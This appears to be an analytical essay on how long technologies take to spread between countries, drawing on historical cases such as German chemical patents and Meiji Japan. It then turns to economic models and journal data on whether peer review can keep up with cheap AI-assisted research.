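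Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave a slightly longer average lag of 47 years. In it they estimated *b* and *c* from American data and applied them to every other country. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, this gave adoption years of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Each date summarises a whole curve, so it can differ from the year the first ship arrived, and Japanese owners were running steamships well before 1901.

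The method often fails to give a usable adoption date. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, 394 gave a date more than ten years before the technology was invented. This happened because some series were too noisy, some began too late, and decolonisation or civil war had distorted the curve in some African countries. Another 51 estimates were too imprecise to use, which left about two-thirds. Older technologies in poor countries were especially likely to be excluded, so those countries' true lags may be longer than the estimates.

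Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. This acceleration was about as strong before 1950 as after, so it began long before the internet.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of delay in adopting technologies lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, so a country that adopts everything 25 years after the United States would be about 40% poorer. Differences in lags could account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries. The calculation assumes that late adoption makes countries poor, although it also results from poverty.

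### Earlier arrival and unequal use

A country may adopt the telephone early and still have very few telephones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated the adoption lag and the intensity of later use separately, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated the lag from the horizontal position of each adoption curve and the intensity of use from its height.

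The average lag was 42 years. Lags shrank over two centuries, by about 1.1% in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones for each year later that a technology was invented. But non-Western countries used the technologies only 47% as intensively as Western countries, and this gap tended to be wider for newer technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average use relative to Western countries |
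|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The widening is very uneven, as the figures for cars and computers show. The year of invention explains only about 11% of the variation in how heavily non-Western countries used the technologies. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop in use for technologies invented after about 1860, but a steady decline fitted the data better.

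An earlier study, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, seems to show the opposite. It found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, and that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Both findings can be true, because late adopters catch up while their use is in its early burst of growth but may then level off well below the leaders.

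The average Western country's income per person was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, it reproduced about three-quarters of the increase. The late arrival of new technologies explained much of the widening in the nineteenth century, while lighter use of them explained the widening in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to find out why use was lighter. A country might have few cars because it has few roads, high taxes or little credit, which have little to do with understanding how a car works.

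More recent technologies give some reason for optimism. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies. They found an average lag of only two years for 4G mobile networks, and more intensive use of 4G in developing countries than in advanced ones. But the 4G figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so the figures are little evidence of actual use. Solar power, which dates from 1954 in their data, spread much more slowly, with an average lag of 56 years.

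### Domestic research and catching up

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's own research helps it absorb outside knowledge, and the same might be true of a country's research. In *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004) tested this on industries in twelve OECD countries by examining whether R&D raised productivity growth more in industries further behind the world leader.

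A simplified version of their approach is

productivity growth = *pR* + *qG* + *sRG*,

where *R* is R&D as a share of output and *G* is the industry's distance behind the leader. The term *pR* captures innovation, and *qG* captures the catching up that happens without any R&D. The last term, *sRG*, is the extra catching up that R&D makes possible. With invented values of 0.4 for *p* and 1 for *s*, one more percentage point of R&D adds 0.4 points to growth for the leader, where *G* is zero, but 0.9 points for an industry with a *G* of 0.5.

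Griffith and colleagues found that R&D mattered both for innovation and for catching up with the leaders. Education also played a major part in productivity growth, while trade had only a small effect. If they are right, studies of the United States alone tend to undervalue R&D, because American industries were often the leaders and had less to copy.

This is better evidence of absorption than the American regressions in Cohen and Levinthal's work, which explained only what firms spent. But firms may raise their R&D in industries they already expect to grow. Errors in measuring productivity can also look like catch-up, since an industry whose productivity is underestimated one year will seem to improve sharply the next. Such errors don't obviously explain why R&D would strengthen the effect, though. All twelve countries also had a good number of scientists and engineers, so the results provide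 little evidence about countries with almost none.

### German patents in American hands

Before the First World War, German firms dominated the chemistry of dyes and drugs. They received 70% of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The United States then seized all enemy-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act and, from 1919, licensed many of them to American firms. The episode is a useful natural experiment because it suddenly let companies use knowledge that they had been legally barred from using.

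Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, studied nearly 130,000 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939. The patent office had sorted these into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and American firms had licensed German patents in 336 of them. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting in those 336 subclasses with the change in the rest. Tariffs and better university training helped American chemists in all the subclasses, so they should not explain the difference between the two groups.

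American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass, an increase of nearly 25% over the average of 0.62, though the paper's abstract puts the overall effect at 20%. The full effect took eight to nine years to appear. Most licensing took place between 1919 and 1922, but the strongest effects were on patents granted after 1931. The patent office took two to three years to grant a patent, so the largest rise in applications began around 1928.

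American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. If so, inventors from other countries should also have patented more in those fields, but French inventors, who could not use the licences, did not. Moser and Voena also repeated the analysis using the number of patents that firms could have licensed in each subclass instead of the number they did license. They concluded that the firms' choices had, if anything, led them to underestimate the effect, because American firms had often taken licences in fields where they were weakest.

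A later paper, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015), complicates this. It found that licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany as well, and concluded that licensing had not discouraged the original inventors. The increase could instead mean that the licensed fields were thriving in more than one country, but the French result counts against a worldwide boom. Historical evidence also suggests that wartime needs had steered licensing towards fields with poorer prospects.

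One reason the knowledge took so long to spread is that the patents left out information. The German company BASF omitted critical information from its patent application for the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst. American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make cinchophen, a gout drug, from a confiscated German patent and failed. This demonstration was not a neutral experiment, since it was done for a lawsuit, but the Haber–Bosch delay suggests that the failure was not a fluke.

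Firms also seem to have learned by making things. Licences held by the chemical company Du Pont had about four times as much effect on its patenting as licences held by other firms. Someone who runs a dye reactor every day finds out which impurities ruin a batch, and this may lead to the next invention. The delay of eight to nine years therefore includes the time firms needed to build plants and get the German methods working, as well as to read and understand the patents. They probably sold their first licensed chemicals well before their rate of invention rose.

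### Technical books in Meiji Japan

In 1870 a person who could read only Arabic had access to about 71 technical books. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) bases that number on a search of library catalogues for books in 33 languages. English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of all technical books. Japanese had almost none, but by 1890 it had more than any language except English and French.

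Japanese lacked words for many of the machines and processes, so publishers needed more than translators. A publisher who coined a full vocabulary would have borne the cost while every competitor shared the benefit. The government of the Meiji period (1868–1912) solved the problem by producing technical dictionaries and paying for translations on a large scale. About 74% of the translators worked for the government.

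Japan's exports changed at about the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji Restoration brought in a reforming government, around 80% of exports were still primary products such as raw materials. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled, and it then stayed at around 60% until the Second World War.

Two trends in one country could coincide by chance, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of English technical manuals for each industry matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched well because, like the patents, they discuss spinning machines and steam engines, while manuals for making charcoal matched poorly. A close match means that British inventions had a lot to offer the industry, whether or not anyone in Japan had translated anything about it.

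From 1880 to 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had export growth 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. The relationship appeared in Japan only after the wave of translation. Regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but weaker pattern, and other regions showed none on average.

These comparisons address several rival explanations. Cheap labour might have favoured textiles, but textile industries in other Asian regions with cheap labour did not benefit in the same way. Railways and modern banks might have driven the growth, but they had also spread to many poor countries that did not grow so rapidly. Manufacturers might have caused the surge in books by asking for manuals, but most of the translators worked for the government, and the industry score does not depend on what they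 chose to translate.

The effect of the books is harder to separate from that of everything else Japan did to learn from abroad. The government hired foreign engineers and sent students overseas, and both would have helped the same industries. The earlier reforms might also have taken twenty years to show results, much as complementary investment takes time to do so in the productivity J-curve. Juhász and colleagues regard access to written technical knowledge as probably necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. The evidence that it helped is fairly strong, but the evidence that it was necessary is weaker because it rests on comparing one country that changed quickly with many that did not.

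The Japanese and American cases are more compatible than they might seem. Written knowledge can spread well when its writer wants the reader to succeed, as with a technical manual that explains to a mill owner how to lay out the building, connect the gears and maintain each machine. But the owner of a patent wants to secure a legal claim, and has good reason to leave out whatever rivals need most.

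### What carries over to AI-generated science

Scientists took up generative AI far faster than countries took up most earlier technologies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common than earlier trends predicted. It estimated that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

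This is a lower bound on how many people used the tools, and it doesn't measure how much they used them. A biologist who asks a chatbot to tidy an abstract may do everything else as before. The comparison with national lags also favors AI, because scientists are educated and have computers, while the national averages include the world's poorest countries. Even so, two years is very fast. A chatbot needs no new building, and a beginner can get something useful from it on the first day.

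Using a result from an AI tool may require much more than using the tool. A biologist can start using an AI system within hours, but if it proposes a new way to make a drug, a manufacturer may still need a plant, trained operators and years of practice. Rapid adoption of the tools could therefore increase the number of results long before anyone can use most of them. Nobody yet has a good estimate of the lag for AI-generated results. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten annual observations. By that standard, nobody could estimate a lag for the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 until the late 2030s.

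The historical lags are poor forecasts for results that exist entirely on a computer. Anyone with the right software can run a published program or check a Lean proof, and BASF could not have hidden a missing step in either. Laboratory work is more like the Haber–Bosch process, but when a German patent left out a step, someone in Germany knew what it was. Du Pont hired chemists away from the German company Bayer in the early 1920s, and Japanese engineers could visit British mills. If an AI system proposes a synthesis that no one has tried, the missing know-how may not exist yet. A chemist can ask the system for more detail, but its answer about how to stop the mixture from clogging a pipe may be only a guess.

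AI also removes some of the obstacles that held countries back. An Arabic reader can now have a technical paper translated in seconds and ask about every paragraph. Meiji Japan needed government dictionaries and years of work to give its readers anything comparable. If the difficulty of reading foreign knowledge mattered as much as Juhász and colleagues believe, AI translation could help poorer countries a great deal, especially with results that come with full instructions. It would help less with results whose key ideas are new to everyone. Japanese translators had to coin words for machines that British engineers already understood, but an AI-generated proof may rest on a construction that no mathematician has explained in any language.

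A good AI tutor might also have shortened the American chemists' eight or nine years by teaching them organic synthesis and suggesting reasons for failed reactions. But they would still have had to build their plants, and a tutor that had read only the German patents would not have known what BASF left out of them.

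## Economic models of cheap research and scarce checking

American chemists who struggled to copy the Haber–Bosch process knew that it worked in Germany, but readers of an AI-written paper often can't be sure that the reported result is real. Economists have recently built several models of this situation, where research becomes cheap to produce while expert attention stays scarce.

The inequality for a verification bottleneck, *N* × *h* ≤ *H*, treats the number of results (*N*), the hours per check (*h*) and the reviewer capacity (*H*) as fixed, but they affect one another. An author who expects a careless review may submit a paper they would otherwise have held back, and a reviewer who keeps receiving worthless papers may stop reviewing. In models that leave out these reactions, cheap research helps less than one might hope, but in models that include them, it can do harm.

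### Making part of the work free

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. AI's effect on a field then depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how much slow tasks bottleneck the whole project.

Jones represents bottlenecks by the kind of average that combines the tasks. With an ordinary average, a laboratory could make up for having no microscope by writing its papers faster. The harmonic mean is more realistic because slow tasks pull it down sharply. For a project that consists of producing a result and checking it, the harmonic mean is

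speed of progress = 1 / (*a*/*x* + *b*/*y*),

where *x* is the speed of producing, *y* is the speed of checking, and the weights *a* and *b* add up to 1.

Suppose both speeds start at 1 and both weights are one half. If AI makes production instantaneous, *a*/*x* falls to zero and progress only doubles, from 1 to 1/0.5, or 2. If checking has a weight of one fifth instead, progress can reach at most 1/0.2, or 5.

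| Speed of producing | Progress if checking has half the weight | Progress if checking has a fifth of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 |

Most of the gain from faster research comes early. When checking has half the weight, a laboratory that already produces results ten times as fast could keep improving its AI for years and see almost no further gain.

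These ceilings assume that the amount of checking stays the same. Jones instead gives the laboratory a fixed budget to divide as it likes, so money saved on tasks that become free can go to the slow ones. If checking used to take half the budget, it can now have all of it, and twice as much checking raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. If checking used to take a fifth, it can grow fivefold, and the ceiling rises from 5 to 25.

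So it matters a great deal whether anyone can buy more checking. Jones holds wages fixed, which makes sense for a single laboratory. But if every cancer laboratory tried to hire five times as many pathologists next year, they would mainly raise pathologists' pay. Most journals don't pay referees, so they have no wage bill to expand, and 5 is probably a better guide than 25 for peer review.

Jones's calculations suggest that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of R&D spending. If that third became infinitely productive and people kept all their current tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the tasks people do now, research would go 4 times as fast, and if they did 90%, 225 times. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Jones expects research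 teams to add verification tasks, which people and AI would share. AI that could reliably check its own work would therefore speed up research much more than AI that only wrote better papers.

The evidence that research behaves like a harmonic mean is fairly thin. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median field was close to a harmonic mean. But those estimates are based on how different people's contributions combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. This is good evidence that something other than computing speed holds economics back, but it does not show that checking does.

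The model also omits results that set research back. A wrong finding about a drug can send ten other laboratories in the wrong direction, but in Jones's equation every task adds to progress, so better AI can speed up research but never slow it down.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

A related argument applies to all kinds of work. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, credits Catalini and colleagues (2026) with the idea that verification becomes the binding constraint as automation gets cheaper. As AI improves, the cost of having a machine do a task falls quickly, but the cost of checking that the machine did it properly falls slowly, if at all, because checking depends on people's time and experience.

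Suppose a data analysis costs $1,000 to do and $200 to check, so $12,000 pays for ten checked analyses. If AI cuts the cost of doing one to $1 and checking still costs $200, the same money pays for 59 checked analyses or 12,000 unchecked ones. A company that skips the checks gets about 200 times as many analyses, while its customers may bear much of the harm from the bad ones. If checking stays expensive, it can therefore lead to unsafe use of unchecked analyses as well as a bottleneck. Fewer people may also be able to check analyses if junior analysts no longer learn by doing them.

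The weak point is the assumption that checking stays expensive. If AI also cut the cost of a check to $5, the company could afford 2,000 checked analyses. The company also doesn't have to check all 12,000. It could check a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong, then carefully check the few analyses it plans to act on.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies similar reasoning to scientific conferences. It defines verification pressure as the number of claims (*N*) times the effort needed to get decisive evidence for each (*h*), divided by the capacity to check (*H*), and adjusted for how decisive the evidence is. When the pressure is 4, reviewers can properly check a quarter of the papers, and they judge the rest by signs such as benchmark scores and impressive-looking technical detail.

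In their model, scores match the true value of papers perfectly as long as reviewers can check everything. If the misleading signs vary as much from paper to paper as true value does, a pressure of 4 lowers the correlation between score and true value to 0.8. Even an unlimited number of papers would lower it only to about 0.7.

The effect on authors could be worse. They divide their effort between doing sound work and making it look good, and looking good helps them only when nobody checks. As checks become rarer and AI makes polishing easier, authors shift effort from substance to appearance. At some point even the first hour of sound work benefits them less than another hour of polishing, and they stop doing sound work.

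You et al. regard this collapse as the default outcome for peer review. That conclusion holds only if checking capacity stays fixed while claims grow exponentially, and if authors care only about their scores. But a chemist who plans to spend ten years building on a result has good reason to want it to be true.

### Good papers and worthless ones

Achim models what happens when authors know more than the journal does about the quality of their papers. In one version of the model, the probability that reviewers confirm a good paper is

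1 − *e*^(−*λr*),

where *r* is the depth of the review and *λ* is how quickly reviewers find decisive evidence. Reviewers never confirm a worthless paper, however long they look.

Suppose that *λ* is 1, that all papers are the same size, and that a journal has one unit of reviewer time, which it divides equally among the papers it reviews. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reviewers spend all the time scheduled, even if they find the decisive evidence early.

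| Papers submitted | Review depth for each | Expected number confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 1 | 0.63 |
| Two good | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Ten good | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| One good, one worthless | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| One good, nine worthless | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A second good paper raises the expected number of papers confirmed from 0.63 to 0.79, because the early part of a review tends to achieve more than the later part. A worthless second paper lowers it to 0.39, so the harm comes more from the mix of submissions than from their number.

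This complicates one of the tests for a verification bottleneck. With ten good papers, reviewers confirm fewer than 10% of submissions, compared with 63% with only one, but they establish more knowledge in total. A falling share of adequately checked papers is therefore a bad sign for anyone who has to rely on a particular paper, but it doesn't prove that scientists as a whole are learning less.

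The formula leaves out the chance that reviewers approve a worthless paper by mistake. If hurried reviewers do this more often, a surge in bad papers does more harm than the table shows.

### How cheap production hides quality

A sensible editor who could tell good papers from worthless ones would not give them equal time. The editor in Achim's model cannot see quality but can see a paper's scope, meaning how much the research attempts. Scope helps indicate quality because ambitious work has traditionally been harder for weak researchers to produce.

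Suppose an editor offers a more valuable review to papers with at least four extra experiments. Weak researchers would work up to three months for that review, since they sometimes have good ideas. If each extra experiment takes them a month, four would take too long, so they submit a modest paper instead. The editor can therefore learn something about quality by counting experiments.

Now suppose AI cuts the work by 90%. The four experiments take the weak researcher less than two weeks, so imitating a strong researcher becomes worthwhile, and the editor can no longer tell the two apart by the number of experiments. The editor could deter imitation again by demanding more than 30 extra experiments, but reviewers would then have to examine all of them.

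Achim proves that this remedy eventually fails. As papers become easier to produce, the editor would need more reviewer time than any finite budget could provide to keep the same difference between the reviews. The editor can instead make the better review less attractive to imitators by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more, but this shifts reviewers' time to where it does the least good.

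Reviewers in the model are volunteers who want their work to contribute to science. They decide how much time to offer before they know which papers they will get, so they base the decision on how much an hour of reviewing contributes on average. In the table above, adding a worthless paper to a good one lowers that average by 38%. Some reviewers will then decide that their own research or teaching is a better use of their time.

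When some reviewers withdraw, the original loss of verified knowledge grows. If each additional hour of reviewing is steadily more burdensome than the last, and 10% more reviewer time would yield 5% more verified knowledge, a direct loss of 3% becomes a loss of about 4%.

Achim's main result is that, beyond some level of production technology, making research even easier to produce cannot increase verified knowledge or reviewer time and may reduce both, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The decline may stop once the editor gives up trying to tell researchers apart and treats them all alike, but under stronger assumptions it continues indefinitely.

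If the editor can see quality directly, weak researchers gain nothing by imitating strong ones. Making research easier to produce then never reduces verified knowledge or reviewer time, and may increase both. Achim's bottleneck therefore arises because the editor can't see quality directly. A journal could ease the bottleneck with reliable early information about a paper, but only if authors can't fake that information. An author's past record, for example, is hard to fake, but an editor who relied on it would shut out unknown researchers with good results.

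Achim does not estimate where the threshold lies, so we can't tell from the model whether science had reached it by 2026. The total benefit to society could also rise while verified knowledge falls, because researchers would spend less time and money on each project. Achim cites survey evidence that a paper's expected contribution is one of the main reasons people agree to review it, but some real reviewers also do it out of duty, and they may keep reviewing for a while after the average paper gets worse.

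Real editors can also look at more than scope. Achim mentions one study in which sophisticated writing predicted publication for papers written by people but predicted failure for papers written with AI help. Polish is not the same as scope, but the result suggests that editors can lose a signal they used to rely on when papers become easier to produce.

### Volume, accuracy and trust

Peer review was under strain before AI could write a paper. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) attributes part of this strain to a feedback loop between the number of submissions and the accuracy of reviews.

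In the basic model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers. Authors know roughly how good their papers are, and submit when the expected reward exceeds the cost of submitting. If publication is worth five times that cost, an author submits whenever the chance of acceptance is above 20%. An author with a mediocre paper and a 15% chance will send it to a less selective journal, so the elite journal's reviewers don't have to read it.

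Less accurate reviewing attracts more of these papers. If careless reviews raise the mediocre paper's chance of acceptance to 22%, its author will submit it to the elite journal after all. The journal then has to give its best reviewers more work or use less suitable ones, so accuracy falls again and still more authors submit. These additional authors have less confidence in their papers, so the average quality of submissions falls as their number grows.

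In a numerical example, replacing one elite journal with several smaller ones raised the quality of the papers they published, but it also increased the load on reviewers because authors could send a rejected paper to the next journal. When reviews are inaccurate, authors learn less from a rejection and are more likely to submit the paper elsewhere.

In the model with one journal, rejecting weak papers without outside review helps everyone, including authors, who submit fewer hopeless papers. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to reject papers this way. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the full benefit of the report, but the extra work tires a reviewer whom the other journals also rely on. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to reject too few papers without review.

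Their equations don't include AI, but AI could easily set off the loop. In *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, AI assistance increases submissions to top journals, which overloads reviewers and makes their judgements less accurate.

The loop need not grow without limit, since each round of extra submissions may be smaller than the one before. Bergstrom and Gross also assume that accuracy falls as the load grows, but they did not measure how fast. The loop will be weak if a journal can find plenty of good reviewers who are not yet busy.

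*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) presents a different model, in which the value of a journal's endorsement can collapse suddenly. That value depends on the share of genuine contributions among the papers the journal accepts. Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to an author when readers trust the journal completely, and going through review costs 70. If the journal accepts 80 genuine papers and 20 worthless ones, acceptance is worth 80, so authors have a reason to submit. If the number of worthless papers rises to 40, acceptance is worth only about 67, less than the cost of review. Researchers with genuine papers start to leave, which lowers the genuine share further and drives out more of them.

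A journal's reputation depends on how many worthless papers it accepts, so it could receive a million of them and keep its reputation if it rejected nearly all of them.

### If AI makes checking cheaper too

Achim assumes that better AI lowers the cost of producing research but not the cost of reviewing it. Even if a chatbot can draft a manuscript in an hour, a busy professor still has to find time to review it. But AI could also reduce the time a review takes.

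The confirmation formula shows how much faster checking would have to become. With one good and one worthless paper, doubling *λ* from 1 to 2 raises the expected number confirmed from 0.39 back to 0.63. With nine worthless papers for every good one, *λ* would have to rise to 10 to reach the same level. In this simple case, reviewers need to work faster in proportion to the total number of papers for each good one.

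Achim also finds that better verification technology never reduces verified knowledge and may increase it. Better technology may also attract reviewers, because they can achieve more in an hour. But Achim holds the cost of producing research fixed in this comparison, and does not work out what happens when AI improves both production and checking, which is the case that matters most.

The assumption that checking gets no cheaper is already wrong for formal proofs and rerunning published analyses, but it is more plausible for clinical trials.

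Bichler and Gopal distinguish papers that are wrong from papers that are valid but hardly worth reading. AI that checks correctness well would help editors only with the first kind. Suppose a journal receives 100 extra submissions. If 80 are wrong and 20 are trivial, a tool that catches errors could remove most of them. If 20 are wrong and 80 are trivial, most will pass, and editors would gain more from a tool that assessed significance. As AI systems get better at doing correct research, trivial papers will probably make up a larger share of the extra submissions.

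According to *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a UC Davis paper that models journal workflows, an AI tool that is less accurate than a human expert can still help if it frees reviewers for deeper work. Suppose an AI tool screens the one good and nine worthless papers in the table. It rejects six of the worthless ones, but also has a 10% chance of rejecting the good one. Reviewers can then spend more time on each remaining paper, and the expected number confirmed doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

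If many journals use the same tool, they may all reject a good paper for the same reason if it falls in the 10% the tool gets wrong, whereas human referees tend to make different mistakes from one another.

Authors can also use the tool before they submit. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie finds that when some authors do this to game the screen, the value of a pass depends on how much effort it takes to pass, not on what the tool can detect. If an AI agent can revise a bad paper overnight until the tool accepts it, a pass is worth very little. This is less of a problem for a proof checker such as Lean, because an author who keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof ends up with a valid proof of the formal statement.

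Hakobyan's *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models reviewers who may have AI write a plausible report without evaluating the paper. In the model, reviewers' effort drops suddenly once AI is capable enough, and editors get less information from the reports. Achim's assumption could therefore be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, since a journal might receive twice as many reports as before and learn less from them.

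### Fees, quotas and paid reviewers

Journals could also respond by raising submission fees. Scott Cunningham argues that they will have to, according to a summary by the economist Joshua Gans. Journals have a fixed amount of space, so AI lets academics write more papers but not publish more. If editors can't easily tell good papers from bad ones, they will raise fees until submissions fall to a number they can handle.

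In Achim's model, a fee can replace the barrier that AI removed. The weak researcher in the earlier example valued the better review at three months' work. If a strong researcher values it at five, and AI has made the extra experiments almost effortless, the editor could charge a fee of, say, four months' pay for larger papers. The weak researcher would then choose the ordinary review, and the strong one would pay the fee. In an example with two types of researcher, Achim finds that such a fee gives the same result as if the editor could see quality directly, provided that production takes little enough work.

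The fee has to depend on scope. If the journal charges the same amount for every paper, the difference between the two reviews does not change, and the weak researcher still prefers to imitate the strong one. A flat fee affects only whether a researcher submits. Yet journal fees are typically flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals, 22.6% of which charged for submission, with a median fee of $143 among those that did.

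A flat fee could still reduce overcrowding. Achim reports that Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) show how optimal fees can prevent the losses that an AI-driven rise in submissions would otherwise cause. A real journal would have to find the right fee without knowing how many papers AI will produce next year or how much each author would pay.

All of these results require that authors with better papers be willing to pay more. But a professor with a large grant may pay $500 to submit a poor paper, while a doctoral student with a brilliant one can't. Bergstrom and Gross think that fees are more likely to select authors whose institutions can pay than authors with better papers. They also suspect that a journal that raised its fee on its own would lose its best authors, who have little to fear from competition and could submit elsewhere. Authors with weaker papers might pay the higher fee to face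 less competition.

A submission fee at one journal may also just send papers to another. Johan Fourie's *The Price of Submission* (2026) treats journals as a ranked system in which authors already lose time waiting for decisions. A slow journal delays an author's next attempt, while a fee discourages submission without adding delay. The fee reduces total refereeing only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. If a fee at the top journal sends 1,000 papers to the second-ranked one, and each gets two reports there too, reviewers still write 2,000 reports.

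Quotas avoid some of the unfairness of fees. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares a fee with a limit on papers per author, such as the one arXiv introduced. A quota makes authors choose their best work, so editors learn something from what each author submits.

Suppose a journal can review two papers. Ana has written papers of quality 9 and 8, and Ben has written papers of quality 5 and 4. Under a quota of one paper per author, the journal gets the 9 and the 5, for an average of 7. If Ana and Ben are equally able to pay, a suitable fee brings in both of Ana's papers, for an average of 8.5. But if Ana has no grant and Ben has a large one, the journal may get both of Ben's, for an average of 4.5. Lawford works out when a quota does at least as well as a fee for the same expected reviewing load. When authors have many papers to submit,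 the fee needed to keep the load down can exclude some authors entirely.

A larger change would be to let authors pay for the reviewer time they use. Achim considers an ideal market in which authors choose how long a review they want and pay its full cost, so they have no reason to hide a paper's quality from the editor. In this market, cheaper research can no longer make society worse off by Achim's measure, which is the value of verified results minus the costs of research and reviewing.

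Paying reviewers would also let journals recruit more of them when submissions rise, which could break the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe. They report that recent experiments with modest payments made reviewing faster, at least in the short run. But reviewers who volunteered out of duty may decide that their time is worth more than the journal offers. Journals would also find it much easier to pay for hours than for careful work. A paid reviewer could have AI write the report in five minutes and bill for five hours, so the journal would need someone to check the reviewers' work.

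## Counts and surveys from journals, preprint servers and scientists

Publishers count every manuscript they receive, so submissions are easier to measure than the capacity to review them. Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest publishers, reported steep rises in submissions for 2025, and arXiv also grew quickly.

| | Submissions, 2024 | Submissions, 2025 | Rise | Articles published, 2024 | Articles published, 2025 |
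|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.5 million | 4.2 million | about 20% | 720,000 | 795,000 |
| Springer Nature | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | more than 30% | 482,000 | 539,000 |
| arXiv | 248,823 | 284,486 | 14.3% | – | – |

Achim takes the submission figures in the first and last rows from the annual reports of RELX, Elsevier's parent company, and from arXiv's statistics page. Springer Nature's *Annual Report 2025* gives its 2025 submissions, and Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements* gives the totals for 2024. Elsevier's article counts come from RELX's *Unique contributions* and *Corporate Responsibility*.

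The publishers' totals overstate the growth in new papers. If Elsevier rejects a manuscript and the author sends it to Springer Nature, the manuscript is counted twice, so more rejections can raise submissions even if nobody writes more. Springer Nature was also gaining market share and launched 50 new journals, so some of its growth came from papers that would otherwise have gone to rivals. Authors normally post a paper on arXiv only once, and arXiv grew more slowly than either publisher in 2025, but its growth then sped up. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv received 230,322 papers from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025.

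### Whether reviewers kept up

The best data on reviewers come from ScholarOne, a submission system that handles roughly a quarter of the world's scholarly articles. Its owner, Silverchair, sells software to publishers. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that ScholarOne journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, says this could mean that authors in growing fields were finding new outlets, or that people were sending low-effort AI papers to the journals least able to screen them.

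Editors dealt with much of the extra load themselves. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on submissions rose by 43%, but desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without outside review, rose by 72%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Together these figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%. The number of papers sent to outside reviewers must also have grown more slowly than submissions.

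The supply of reviews seems to have grown very little. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's annual report. But editors sent more than twice as many invitations in 2024, so the number of reviews that people agreed to write was roughly flat, or somewhat higher if invitations did much more than double. The pool of potential reviewers grew by 54% over about the same period, so the average person in it agreed to about a third fewer reviews.

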